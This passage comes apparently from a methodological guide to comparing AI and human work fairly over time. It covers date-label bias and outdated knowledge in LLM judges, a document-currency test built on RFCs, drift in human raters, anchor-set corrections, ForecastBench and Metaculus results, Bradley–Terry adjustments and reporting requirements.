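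Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit is irrelevant and change it when the edit matters. A judge can be stable under irrelevant edits but insensitive to relevant ones. Among judges with high stability, the researchers report a score of 0.945 for stability but only 0.319 for sensitivity. Swapping date labels tests a judge's stability, and changing the date as of which it must judge the texts tests its sensitivity.

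### Preference for a recent label

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) attached false dates to texts and measured how the LLM judges' verdicts changed. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each compared 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. The prompt described one text in each pair as recent (2025) and the other as old (1950). The researchers then swapped the two labels and left everything else unchanged.

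| Judge | Texts | First text wins when labelled 2025 | First text wins when labelled 1950 | Verdict shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ELI5 | 72% | 42% | 30 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ELI5 | 58% | 42% | 16 points |
| GPT-4o | LitBench | 77% | 61% | 16 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LitBench | 77% | 73% | 4 points |

The researchers define the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip when the labels are swapped, but they calculate it as the first text's win rate when it has the newer label minus its win rate when it has the older one. For GPT-4o on ELI5, this is 72 − 42 = 30 points. The two measures are equal only if every flip favours the newer label. If 35% of verdicts had moved towards the newer label and 5% towards the older one, 40% would have flipped, but the difference would still be 30 points.

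In a real comparison, the model's text usually has the newer date, so only one of the two labellings occurs. If the labels have equal and opposite effects, the bias in the win rate is half the shift, or 15 points for GPT-4o on ELI5, which would raise a 50% win rate to 65%.

Gemini chose the first story about three-quarters of the time, regardless of its label. Perhaps the first stories were better, or perhaps Gemini favours whichever story comes first. The researchers did not swap the order of the stories, so these results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

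Preferring the newer label is sometimes reasonable. The ELI5 prompt asked about correctness, and a scientific explanation from 1950 is more likely to contain an error that later research exposed. A judge that can't check every claim might sensibly use the date as a clue. This justification is weaker for short stories, and it doesn't help an evaluator who wants a verdict on the text itself.

The follow-up study, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), tested six judges. On ELI5, the shift was 13 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 30 for GPT-4o, 32 for Qwen3 and 37 for both Gemma 3 and Llama 3. On the stories, it ranged from 9 points for Gemini to 71 for Claude 3 Haiku.

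The researchers also counted how often each judge's explanations mentioned the date. Claude's never did, despite its 71-point shift, and neither did GPT-4o's or Llama's. On ELI5, Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of explanations and Qwen in 57%, but both still shifted by more than 30 points. An evaluator therefore can't detect this bias by reading the explanations, and a judge that mentions the date may still have it.

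Date labels also affect models that rank search results. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked four models to choose one passage from each pair that human assessors had rated equally relevant to a search query. They then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked again. Qwen2.5-72B reversed 8.9% of its choices on average, and Llama 3 8B reversed 25.2%.

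These reversal rates are not directly comparable with the verdict shifts, because the older date always went on the passage the model had preferred. Some reversals may also have come simply from adding text. Giving both passages the same date would have shown how many.

In another test, Fang and colleagues had seven models rank 100 passages with artificial dates one year apart, from 1926 to 2025. Adding the dates made the top ten results newer for every model, by an average of 0.8 to 4.8 years, which is a small shift on a list that covers a century. Larger models were usually less susceptible, though Llama 3 70B reversed more of its choices between highly relevant passages than the 8B version did.

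All three studies used models that are now at least a year old, and the pairwise tests used dates 45 or 75 years apart. The bias may be smaller in a current judge, or when the dates are as close as June 2024 and November 2026. The published figures are a reason to test for the bias, but evaluators have to measure its size with the judge and dates they will use.

### Judges with outdated knowledge

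The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) warned that a judge unaware of the latest guidelines might prefer an outdated answer, believing it more accurate. It suggested letting judges consult current sources. More recent studies have measured how often models make this error and how much sources and instructions help.

The clearest figures come from the citation test in *HALLMARK*. It measures how often a model treats real papers as invented, and the same mistake about recent facts would hurt the model's market report, though the test is not a pairwise comparison. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024, wrongly flagged 41.1% of the real papers in the main set, almost all of them from 2021 to 2023. It wrongly flagged 75.9% of the real papers in a newer set from 2024 and 2025, and 99.3% of those from 2025 alone.

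A later cutoff helped but did not solve the problem. GPT-5.4, with training data up to August 2025, flagged 41.3% of the real papers in the newer set. It flagged 28% of those from 2024, even though they came out before its cutoff.

Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 7.3% of the newer papers. In a separate check on 150 of them, it accepted 84% of those whose authors it could not name. This shows that a judge can encounter an unfamiliar fact without assuming it is false, so evaluators learn more from testing a judge's behaviour than from knowing its cutoff.

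Reminding the models of their cutoffs had mixed results. GPT-5.1 stopped flagging real papers from the newer set, but mainly because it answered "uncertain" for 94.4% of them. It also answered "uncertain" for 52.7% of the older papers, where there was less reason for doubt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more selective, answering "uncertain" for 48.9% of the newer papers and 8.7% of the older ones. In a pairwise comparison, such answers would probably become ties or arbitrary choices.

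When the researchers gave Sonnet database lookup tools, its false alarm rate on the main set rose from about 13% to 43%. The models tended to flag a citation as soon as one database had no record of it, although every database lacks some real papers, especially recent ones. Judges that can search need to be told that a missing result does not prove a claim false.

Models don't reliably indicate when their knowledge is outdated. In the study of German law, Prior and colleagues found that models without search rarely declined to answer questions about recent amendments and usually applied the old rule with confidence. These models were answering questions rather than judging texts, but a judge relying on an outdated rule could confidently reject a correct answer.

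Giving a judge the facts helps only if the judge uses them. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate matched the reference. It then replaced the reference with a wrong answer, so a candidate repeating that answer should pass. On FreshQA, a set of questions that includes changing facts, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 97.1% to 64.3%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.1%.

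Some of those replacements were absurd, such as swapping the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon for someone who never played football. When the wrong answer was plausible, such as another goalkeeper, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only 8.4 points. Real news is usually plausible, so the smaller drop is probably the better guide. The effect was also weaker for facts that change quickly, perhaps because the judges' prior beliefs about them were weaker. A judge should therefore accept a dated article about a merger more readily than a correction to a well-known scientific fact.

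Stronger instructions to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss on the absurd replacements from 32.8 points to 21.5. Asking the model to reason step by step slightly increased the loss on absurd replacements but reduced the loss on plausible ones to 2.1 points.

It is unclear whether newer judges are generally better at this. *Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o favoured its own knowledge when grading answers, and suggests that stronger models may make the problem worse. But in Lee and colleagues' work, GPT-5 lost at most three points on each of four datasets.

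### The document-currency test

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, designed a test of whether a judge can tell that a cited document is out of date. They used internet standards called Requests for Comments (RFCs), because the publisher's index records which RFC replaced which, and when. The index gave them correct answers for 48 replacements without human labelling.

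For example, RFC 6312, on mobile networks, came out in July 2011, and RFC 6342 replaced it a month later. Each question asks which document specifies a topic as of a stated date, and the judge has to check an answer that someone else has supplied. The researchers wrote four items for each replacement:

| Item | Document the answer cites | As-of date | Is the answer correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | The old RFC | After the replacement | No |
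| Control | The new RFC | After the replacement | Yes |
| Date control | The old RFC | Before the replacement | Yes |
| Decoy | An older RFC that a newer one updates but does not replace | After the update | Yes |

The fault and the date control contain the same answer and differ only in the date in the question. A judge that rejects every old document will catch the fault but fail the date control. The decoy identifies a judge that rejects any document when a newer one covers the same subject.

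The test then proceeds as follows:

1. The judge receives the question, the answer, and the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. The researchers remove any sentence in the abstracts that mentions the replacement, so the judge has to infer it.
2. In some runs the judge also receives a line from an amendment record, a list of which documents have replaced which.
3. The judge passes or flags the answer and chooses a reason from a fixed list. A fault counts as caught only if the reason is that a later document had replaced the cited one.
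4. The researchers delete half the replacements from the record and repeat the test. For these 24 faults, the record now wrongly lists the old document as in force.

With a correct record, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. This is weak evidence of the judges' ability, because a simple program that looked up each document in the record would have caught all 48. The 24 faults with deleted entries are a more useful test, and the table shows how many of them each judge caught.

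| Judge | Documents only | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled as unverified | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, even though it still had the documents. This also happened when the researchers deleted a different random half of the entries. The judges passed most of the missed answers without comment. The wording "no replacement recorded" was true, but it didn't get the judges to catch those answers again.

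Warning the judges that the record omitted some replacements brought three of the four back to roughly their original level, but their false alarms returned. With the "in force" wording, GPT-5.5 and Gemini had wrongly flagged none of the 48 decoys. With the warning, GPT-5.5 flagged eight and Gemini six, the same as when they had only the documents. Claude's false alarms rose from four to seven. The judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the documents, rather than weighing one against the other.

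Shah and colleagues can't say why the judges deferred to the record. Trusting an official-looking record is reasonable if nothing suggests that it has gaps. The reply format may also have hidden some doubts. When the researchers added "the record conflicts with the evidence" to the list of reasons, Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 faults, but no other judge chose it more than three times.

The four judges passed nearly all the date controls, but an earlier pilot shows why the controls are necessary. When given both documents and no record, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 faults, about the same rate as the leading models. It also flagged 43 of the 48 date controls, where the same citation was correct, because it was rejecting old documents whatever the date in the question. Adding two worked examples to the prompt, including one correct answer that should pass, reduced those false alarms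 to five.

The test covers only whole documents on one technical subject. A replacement RFC often repeats most of the old title and abstract, and every decoy that the judges flagged had nearly the same title as its newer neighbour, so the judges may have treated the similarity as evidence of replacement. A news article about a merger will not resemble the old report in this way. The method also applies to market reports, but the percentages may be different for them.

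### A test for pairwise judges

An evaluator can build a similar test from comparisons with known answers by changing one thing at a time. The judge should get the same as-of instruction as human raters would, and the evaluator should hold constant any date that software adds to the judge's prompt.

| Test | What the evaluator changes | What a good judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Order swap | Which text comes first | Chooses the same text |
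| Label swap | Which text carries the newer date | Chooses the same text |
| Date control | The as-of date | Changes its choice only if the correct answer has changed |
| Dated sources | Whether the judge receives them | Accepts true recent facts and rejects false ones |

The label swap needs texts without time-bound facts, such as two guides to long division. If a report labelled June 2024 describes a merger in 2025, the label must be wrong, and a judge would be right to react to it. The evaluator should use the real dates of the comparison and run each pair four times, once for each combination of order and labelling. Suppose that, averaged over the two orders, the model's guide wins 62% of comparisons with the newer label and 52% with the older one. The usual labelling then probably adds about half of that 10-point difference, or five points, to the model's win rate.

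For the date control, the evaluator can make two copies of the banker's report without date labels, one describing the two delivery firms as rivals and the other describing the merged company. The judge should prefer the first copy as of June 2024 and the second as of December 2026. Because the pair contains both the old and new answers, a single comparison replaces both the fault and the control in the RFC test.

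The pairwise test also needs a decoy to catch judges that always choose the version with the more dramatic recent news. Suppose two other firms agreed in 2025 to share a depot but remained separate. One copy of the report describes this correctly, while the other says they merged. The judge should choose the correct copy on both dates.

The evaluator should run the December 2026 items first without sources and then with a fact sheet. The sheet could contain a short list of changes and the dated articles that support it. If the judge rejects the real merger without the sheet but accepts it with the sheet, its knowledge is out of date but it can use new evidence. If it also accepts the false merger, it is probably accepting anything recent.

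In a further run, the evaluator can delete the real merger from the list of changes but leave the article about it in the sheet. A judge that now prefers the copy with two rivals is treating the list as complete, as Gemini did with the amendment record. Warning the judge that the list may have gaps could help, but the evaluator should then rerun the decoys to check whether false alarms return. The evaluator should also give the judge a way to report that the list and the articles disagree.

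A small test can reveal a serious fault. If six verdicts change between two conditions, the probability that all six move in the same direction by chance is 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3%. Mild preferences take many more pairs to detect. Suppose that swapping the labels on 100 pairs moves 12 verdicts towards the newer label and 4 towards the older one. The net shift is eight percentage points, but a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

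### Which results should disqualify a judge

A judge that ignores the as-of date should not decide comparisons in which relevant facts have changed. Suppose it chooses the merged company in 90% of pairs as of December 2026 and in 88% as of June 2024. The date hardly affects its verdicts, although the 90% figure alone would look excellent. The evaluator can add worked examples, which helped Qwen, and test the judge again on new items. If it still fails, the evaluator should replace it. Human raters' results on the same items provide a realistic standard.

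Evaluators should also exclude a judge from comparisons involving recent events if it still marks true recent facts as errors after receiving dated sources. It may still be suitable for tasks in which nothing relevant has changed. If it makes these errors only without sources, evaluators can keep it and provide dated sources every time.

How much label preference is acceptable depends on the size of the lead the evaluator hopes to measure. In the earlier example, the model won 55% of comparisons when both sides had old information, five points more than an even result. A judge with a 10-point label shift could produce that lead from the dates alone. Hiding the labels may solve the problem, but the evaluator should check for clues in the text that have the same effect. If the shift remains large compared with the lead, the judge is unsuitable.

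Evaluators should not accept a judge that fails these tests just because it agrees well with human raters. Chen and colleagues found that a method using only the surface form of the answers could reproduce 67.4% of human votes on MT-Bench, a well-known set of chatbot comparisons. A judge can therefore agree with people fairly often without responding to the facts that matter. Evaluators also should not average the results of the different tests, because a judge that never changes its verdict would pass every label swap and fail every date control.

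The evaluator should set the limits before seeing any win rates and repeat the test in every round, even if the judge's name stays the same. In *HALLMARK*, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of the main set's real papers in May 2026 and 15.4% in September.

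## Adjusting for time differences that remain

Human raters' standards can also change between rounds. If raters compare one model with the banker's report in 2024 and another model with the same report in 2026, the second group may be stricter, even with identical instructions. Statistical methods can correct part of this difference, and sometimes part of the effect of information dates that the evaluator couldn't match. Every such correction relies on something common to both periods, such as a fixed pair of texts or a model that answered both sets of questions.

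### How judges' standards drift

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measured this drift on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt and read answers from two unnamed models, then vote for one answer, call a tie, or say that both are bad. The study analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions were fixed, so any trend had to come from the voters, their prompts or the way the site ran.

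The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Harder prompts don't seem to explain this, because controlling for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty lowered the trend only to about 1.6 points a month. People who voted over at least a month became harsher, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. The researchers think people came to expect more as AI improved, though they can't separate this from other changes over the same months.

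Choices between the two answers were much steadier than the share of "both are bad" votes, which rose by about 14 points over seven and a half months in 2024. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend over the same period (0.00 points a month), and the 95% interval for its total change was about two points either way. The stronger model's share fell in 2023, but few people were voting then.

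This helps pairwise comparisons, but the way ties are counted can reintroduce the drift. Suppose a model consistently wins two-thirds of the votes that pick a winner, and such votes fall from 70% to 56% of the total, about the size of the decline in 2024. If only wins count, the model's score falls from 47% to 37%, although nobody's preference between the two models has changed. If each vote without a winner counts as half a win, the score falls only from 62% to 59%.

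The study compared models with one another, so preferences between human and AI writing may be less steady. For example, readers who have learned to recognise AI prose might like it less than they did in 2023.

### Using an anchor set

The drift was similar across models, so it can be corrected. For each of 18 models with many votes, Chen and colleagues estimated how "both are bad" votes changed from month to month on pairs that did not include that model. They then subtracted those changes from the votes on the model's own pairs. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting worse. Afterwards, three still had a significant upward trend and one had a downward trend.

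An evaluator can make the same correction with an anchor set, a group of fixed items that judges reassess in every period. On Chatbot Arena, the models were fixed but the prompts were new each time. The researchers suggest that fixed prompts and answers would be a stricter anchor. For a comparison with human work, each item could be an old human text paired with a saved output from an old model. The evaluator should mix these pairs into each round without telling the judges which they are.

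Suppose the old model wins 55% of the anchor comparisons in 2024 and 60% in 2026. Its log-odds of winning have risen by 0.20 even though no text has changed, so the judges have become more favourable to AI writing. If a new model wins 68% of its comparisons in 2026 (log-odds of 0.75), subtracting 0.20 gives log-odds of 0.55, which is a win rate of 63% by the 2024 standard.

The anchors must not contain facts that go out of date. If the banker's report is an anchor and the judges learn of the merger between rounds, its win rate will change both because the report has aged and because the judges' standards have drifted. Guides to long division would be safer, provided judges' standards for them drift in the same way as their standards for market reports.

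A correction based on a small anchor set can also add more error than it removes. With 400 independent judgements in each round, the change of 0.20 has a 95% interval from about −0.08 to 0.49, so the evaluator should report the result with and without the correction. Chen and colleagues give another reason to keep the uncorrected figure: people's needs may really have grown, and a measure of current satisfaction should reflect that.

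### When the human work cannot be repeated

Anchors can't correct for a change in the tasks themselves. This is the problem in ForecastBench, a Forecasting Research Institute benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, but AI systems answer new questions every two weeks. Asking people the 2024 questions now wouldn't be a fair test, because many of the outcomes are known.

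A plain average of Brier scores would be unfair. *An IRT forecasting model* points out that such an average depends on which events a person forecast. ForecastBench therefore adjusts each score for the difficulty of the question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

adjusted score = *b* − *γ* + *γ̄*

Here *b* is the forecaster's Brier score on the question, *γ* is the question's estimated difficulty, and *γ̄* is the average difficulty of all the questions. Suppose a person scores 0.06 on an easy question with a difficulty of 0.05, and a model scores 0.18 on a hard one with a difficulty of 0.20. If the average difficulty is 0.125, the adjusted scores are 0.135 for the person and 0.105 for the model. Lower scores are better, so the model does better after the adjustment, even though its raw score is much worse.

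The result depends on how well the benchmark estimates difficulty. Half of its questions come from prediction platforms, and it estimates their difficulty as the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the public data, calculates the superforecasters' adjusted score from the 57 market questions that had resolved. The superforecasters averaged 0.0830 on these questions and the market averaged 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. Adding the average difficulty of 0.0769 gives an adjusted score of 0.0596.

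The other half are dataset questions, which software generates from sources such as share prices and records of conflicts. For these, ForecastBench fits a model in which each score is the sum of an overall average, an effect for the forecaster, an effect for the question's difficulty and random error. Forecasters who answered questions from several rounds link those rounds together. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, so the two can be compared only indirectly, through other models.

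These links can fail because models' knowledge goes out of date. Suppose lower scores are better, and an old model without search scores 0.12 on questions from 2024 and 0.16 on questions from 2025. The adjustment treats the later questions as 0.04 harder. If people scored 0.10 on the 2024 questions and a new model scored 0.13 on the 2025 ones, the new model's adjusted score is 0.09, and it appears to beat the people. But if the old model did worse only because it lacked recent news, the later questions were no harder and the people were better. ForecastBench limits this problem by leaving models out of the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff.

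Even the published human score changes over time. ForecastBench converts adjusted scores to a Brier Index, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines as (1 − √score) × 100%. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August. Their forecasts had not changed, but the average difficulty of the question pool had risen by 36.9%. An evaluator should therefore compare people and models only by their scores on the same day's leaderboard.

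### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for equal accuracy was 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

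Those p-values mean that the data don't rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than evidence that accuracy is equal. The institute acknowledges that it last surveyed superforecasters in 2024 and that the comparison relies on an extrapolation that "grows less reliable over time". It also considers the results more consistent with equal accuracy than with an AI lead.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within weeks. In *Not So Fast*, it argues that AI systems that kept improving were being compared with two-year-old forecasts from people who worked largely alone and rarely updated their predictions. Superforecasters usually discuss questions in teams, which the company says improves accuracy. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, it adds that the participants had too many questions and too little time, and that AI developers now know what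 kinds of dataset questions to expect.

These objections matter less if the claim is only that AI matches what these people did in July 2024, rather than the best that superforecasters can do. But the developers' knowledge of the question types is a problem for either claim, because it is an advantage of entering later and adjusting for the difficulty of each question does not remove it.

Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems copy market prices. ForecastBench includes a recent price with each market question on its main leaderboard, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. The superforecasters saw prices too, so copying doesn't explain why a system would do better than them. But a system can match their accuracy while contributing much less information of its own. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) estimated how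 much information each forecast adds to the price. Frontier models added almost nothing over 25 rounds, while the superforecasters added about 75 times as much in the one round with human data.

A new human round would replace much of this extrapolation with direct evidence. The institute planned one for fall 2026, but it does not appear to have published results by 5 December.

An evaluator could instead give a later AI system the original questions, which removes the need to adjust for differences in difficulty. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) did this with 498 questions from the July 2024 set and found its system indistinguishable from superforecasters. But a system run in 2025 may have learned the outcomes in training or may find them through search, so the reliability of the result depends on how well the evaluator controls this leakage.

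### Asking both sides the same new questions

Metaculus avoids both problems by hiring human forecasters each season. In its FutureEval tournament, a team of ten professionals answers some of the same questions as the AI bots, at about the same time and before anyone knows the outcomes. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, where 0 means the teams did equally well. This lead could easily be chance (two-sided p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 1.25 points over 99 shared questions in spring 2026, and by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025.

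The summer gap was small, but the estimate is imprecise. A difference of 0.26 with a p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly a 6.5-point lead for the professionals to a 6-point lead for the bots. The spring interval was narrower, from 4.87 points in the professionals' favour to 2.37 in the bots'.

The data behind "AI has likely reached parity" and the data behind "professionals beat bots" are both compatible with equal accuracy and with a small lead for either side. The two projects also measured different things. ForecastBench compared single AI systems with superforecasters who worked mostly alone in 2024, while Metaculus compared a team of bots with a team of professionals in 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer round.

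Metaculus's design is better for deciding who forecasts better now, because it needs no adjustment for difficulty. Its main drawback is the cost of human work. The organisers limited this in spring by giving the professionals only a third of the bots' 297 questions. Evaluators with a frozen human baseline could likewise commission new human texts for a random tenth of the tasks each year. If the model's lead over the new texts clearly differs from its lead over the old texts on the same tasks, a statistical correction to the old baseline is not enough.

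### Older control groups in clinical trials

Medical statisticians face a similar choice in platform trials, which test several treatments over many years against a shared control group. If a trial adds a drug in the third year, patients who entered the control group in the first two years are that drug's non-concurrent controls. Including them makes the estimate of the drug's effect more precise but can bias it, because ordinary care or the mix of patients may have changed since they joined.

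A common remedy is to include a term in the analysis for each period of the trial. This works if changes over time affected every group equally on the scale of the analysis. If ordinary care improved in a way that helped the control patients but not those taking the new drug, the correction would be wrong.

Such a trial keeps adding people to its control group, so statisticians can measure how that group's results change over time. A frozen human baseline has no later work to measure, so an evaluator has to estimate the change from models that ran in both periods and assume that human results would have changed by the same amount. That is a much stronger assumption, and the best way to test it is to collect a small sample of new human work.

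### Adding the date gap to a Bradley–Terry model

A Bradley–Terry model estimates one strength for each author from many pairwise comparisons. If author *i* has strength *θ*ᵢ and author *j* has strength *θ*ⱼ, the probability that *i* wins is 1/(1 + e^−(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ)), so the log-odds of a win are *θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ. The model can compare two authors who were never paired directly if they are linked through common opponents. *FrontierFinance* (2026) used this method to rank finance questions by difficulty. It placed 227 outside questions on its own scale by comparing each with about 30 anchor questions.

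To allow for newer information, the evaluator adds a term for the gap between information dates, *t*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ, in years:

log-odds that *i* wins = *θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ + *δ*(*t*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ)

The coefficient *δ* is the advantage of having one more year of information when both authors' strengths stay the same. If *δ* is 0.20, an extra year raises a 50% win rate to 55%.

For the four invented win rates from the two-by-two design, with information dates 2.42 years apart, the best fit has the model leading in strength by about 0.25 and a *δ* of about 0.20 a year. Newer information adds about 0.50 over the whole gap.

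The evaluator can estimate *δ* only if at least one author appears with two information dates, as both do in the two-by-two design. If each author has only one date, the evaluator can't separate the effect of an author's strength from the effect of newer information. A regression on many models' scores has the same problem. Statisticians call a coefficient like this unidentified. Software may still print a value for it, but that value comes from default settings or extra assumptions.

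If the human texts have different dates, an evaluator could treat all the human authors as one and let the time gap vary from task to task. The resulting estimate assumes that the older texts were as good for their time as the newer ones, and that the model is equally good at the tasks with older texts and those with newer ones.

The equation also assumes that every year of newer information is worth the same, although what changed usually matters more than the length of the gap. The choice of scale can also affect the result, since a straight line on one scale can be a curve on another. When ForecastBench switched from Brier scores to the Brier Index, its straight-line projection of when AI would match superforecasters moved from March to May 2027, even though the forecasts being scored had not changed.

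An indicator of whether anything relevant to the task changed between the two dates is often better than the gap in years. Suppose the current model wins 56% of comparisons on unchanged tasks and 71% on changed ones, a difference of 0.65 in log-odds. Some of this difference may arise because the changed tasks are in subjects that suit the model. To check, the evaluator can run the date-limited model on the same tasks. If it wins 56% on unchanged tasks and 59% on changed ones, the subjects account for about 0.12 of the difference, leaving 0.53 for newer information.

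If the judging spans several rounds, the equation needs another term for each round. An anchor set makes it possible to estimate these terms. Without one, the score of a model that appears in only one round could reflect either the model's strength or that round's judges.

### How precise 400 comparisons are

For a win rate *p* from *n* independent comparisons, the standard error of the log-odds is approximately 1/√(*np*(1 − *p*)). Each of the four cells has 400 comparisons, so its standard error is about 0.10. Counting ties as half a win makes the true standard error slightly smaller. The table applies the formula to the invented win rates.

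| Quantity | Estimate in log-odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Current model's lead over the original text | 0.75 | 0.54 to 0.96 |
| Model's lead when both have old information | 0.20 | 0.00 to 0.40 |
| Model's lead when both have current information | 0.28 | 0.08 to 0.48 |
| Value of newer information against the original text | 0.55 | 0.27 to 0.84 |
| Effect of updating the human text | 0.47 | 0.18 to 0.76 |
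| Interaction | 0.03 | −0.37 to 0.43 |

This is enough to show that newer information helped, but not whether it added a quarter of a log-odds unit or more than three-quarters. The model's lead with old information is barely distinguishable from zero. Averaging the two leads on equal information gives 0.24, with a narrower interval of 0.10 to 0.38. The interaction is very imprecisely estimated, and distinguishing 0.03 from zero would take more than 70,000 comparisons per cell.

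Real intervals are usually wider, because comparisons on the same topic tend to go the same way. The delivery merger might affect a report on competitors, a price forecast and a guide for shops, so those three tasks provide less evidence than three unrelated ones. Suppose the 400 comparisons consist of ten on each of 40 topics, and the correlation between results on the same topic is 0.1. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large, as if there were about 210 independent comparisons. The interval around a 55% win rate widens from about five points either way to almost seven, so it includes 50%.

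Topics and dates can matter a great deal. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), the choice of question accounted for 85.2% of the variation in forecasting scores, and the choice among seven models for 0.5%. A pairwise comparison removes some of this variation because both sides have the same task. In the Arena study, allowing for events that affected all votes in the same week raised the standard error of the main trend from 0.07 to 0.18.

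Resampling by topic produces an interval that allows for these correlations:

1. Group the tasks so that any event likely to affect several of them falls within one topic.
2. Draw topics at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. Some topics will appear more than once and others not at all.
3. For each topic drawn, include all its comparisons from all four cells. This keeps the cells matched, so a topic that favours the model everywhere largely cancels out of the differences between them.
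4. Recalculate the four log-odds and the differences between them.
5. Repeat about 2,000 times, and use the middle 95% of the results for each quantity as its interval.

With only five or ten topics, even this interval will be unreliable. Adding topics helps more than adding judges, so 400 comparisons from 400 unrelated tasks are more informative than four judgements on each of 100 tasks. If a few judges made most of the comparisons, the evaluator should also check how much leaving out each judge changes the results.

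Testing many models can also make the best one look better than it is. In a survey described in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one respondent warned that with enough evaluations, an AI system would eventually beat the human score by chance. If twenty models were all as good as the human authors, and each faced 400 independent comparisons, the best of them would win about 55% of its comparisons on average. Metaculus avoided this bias in spring 2026 by choosing its ten bots by their performance on questions that the professionals did not answer. An evaluator can likewise choose the best model on one set of tasks and report its win rate on another.

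### What to report

A reader needs the following details to judge how much of a win rate could come from differences in time:

- **Purpose:** the question that the win rate answers, and the date as of which judges assessed the texts.
- **Information dates:** a range for each side, the evidence for it, and any date in the model's prompt.
- **Human texts:** who wrote them, when they became public, whether the authors used AI, and whether the model could have read them.
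- **Date adjustments:** any restriction on the model, update to the human texts or masking, with the results of tests for leakage and damage.
- **Judging:** the full instructions, when the judging took place, and the judges' results on the pilot items and date controls.
- **Counts:** wins, losses, ties and any "both are bad" votes in each cell, so that readers can apply a different rule for ties.
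- **Relevant changes:** separate results for tasks where something relevant changed and tasks where nothing did.
- **Corrections:** results before and after any statistical adjustment, the anchor results for each round, and the assumptions behind the adjustment.
- **Precision:** the number of topics, tasks, judges and models tested, with intervals from resampling by topic.
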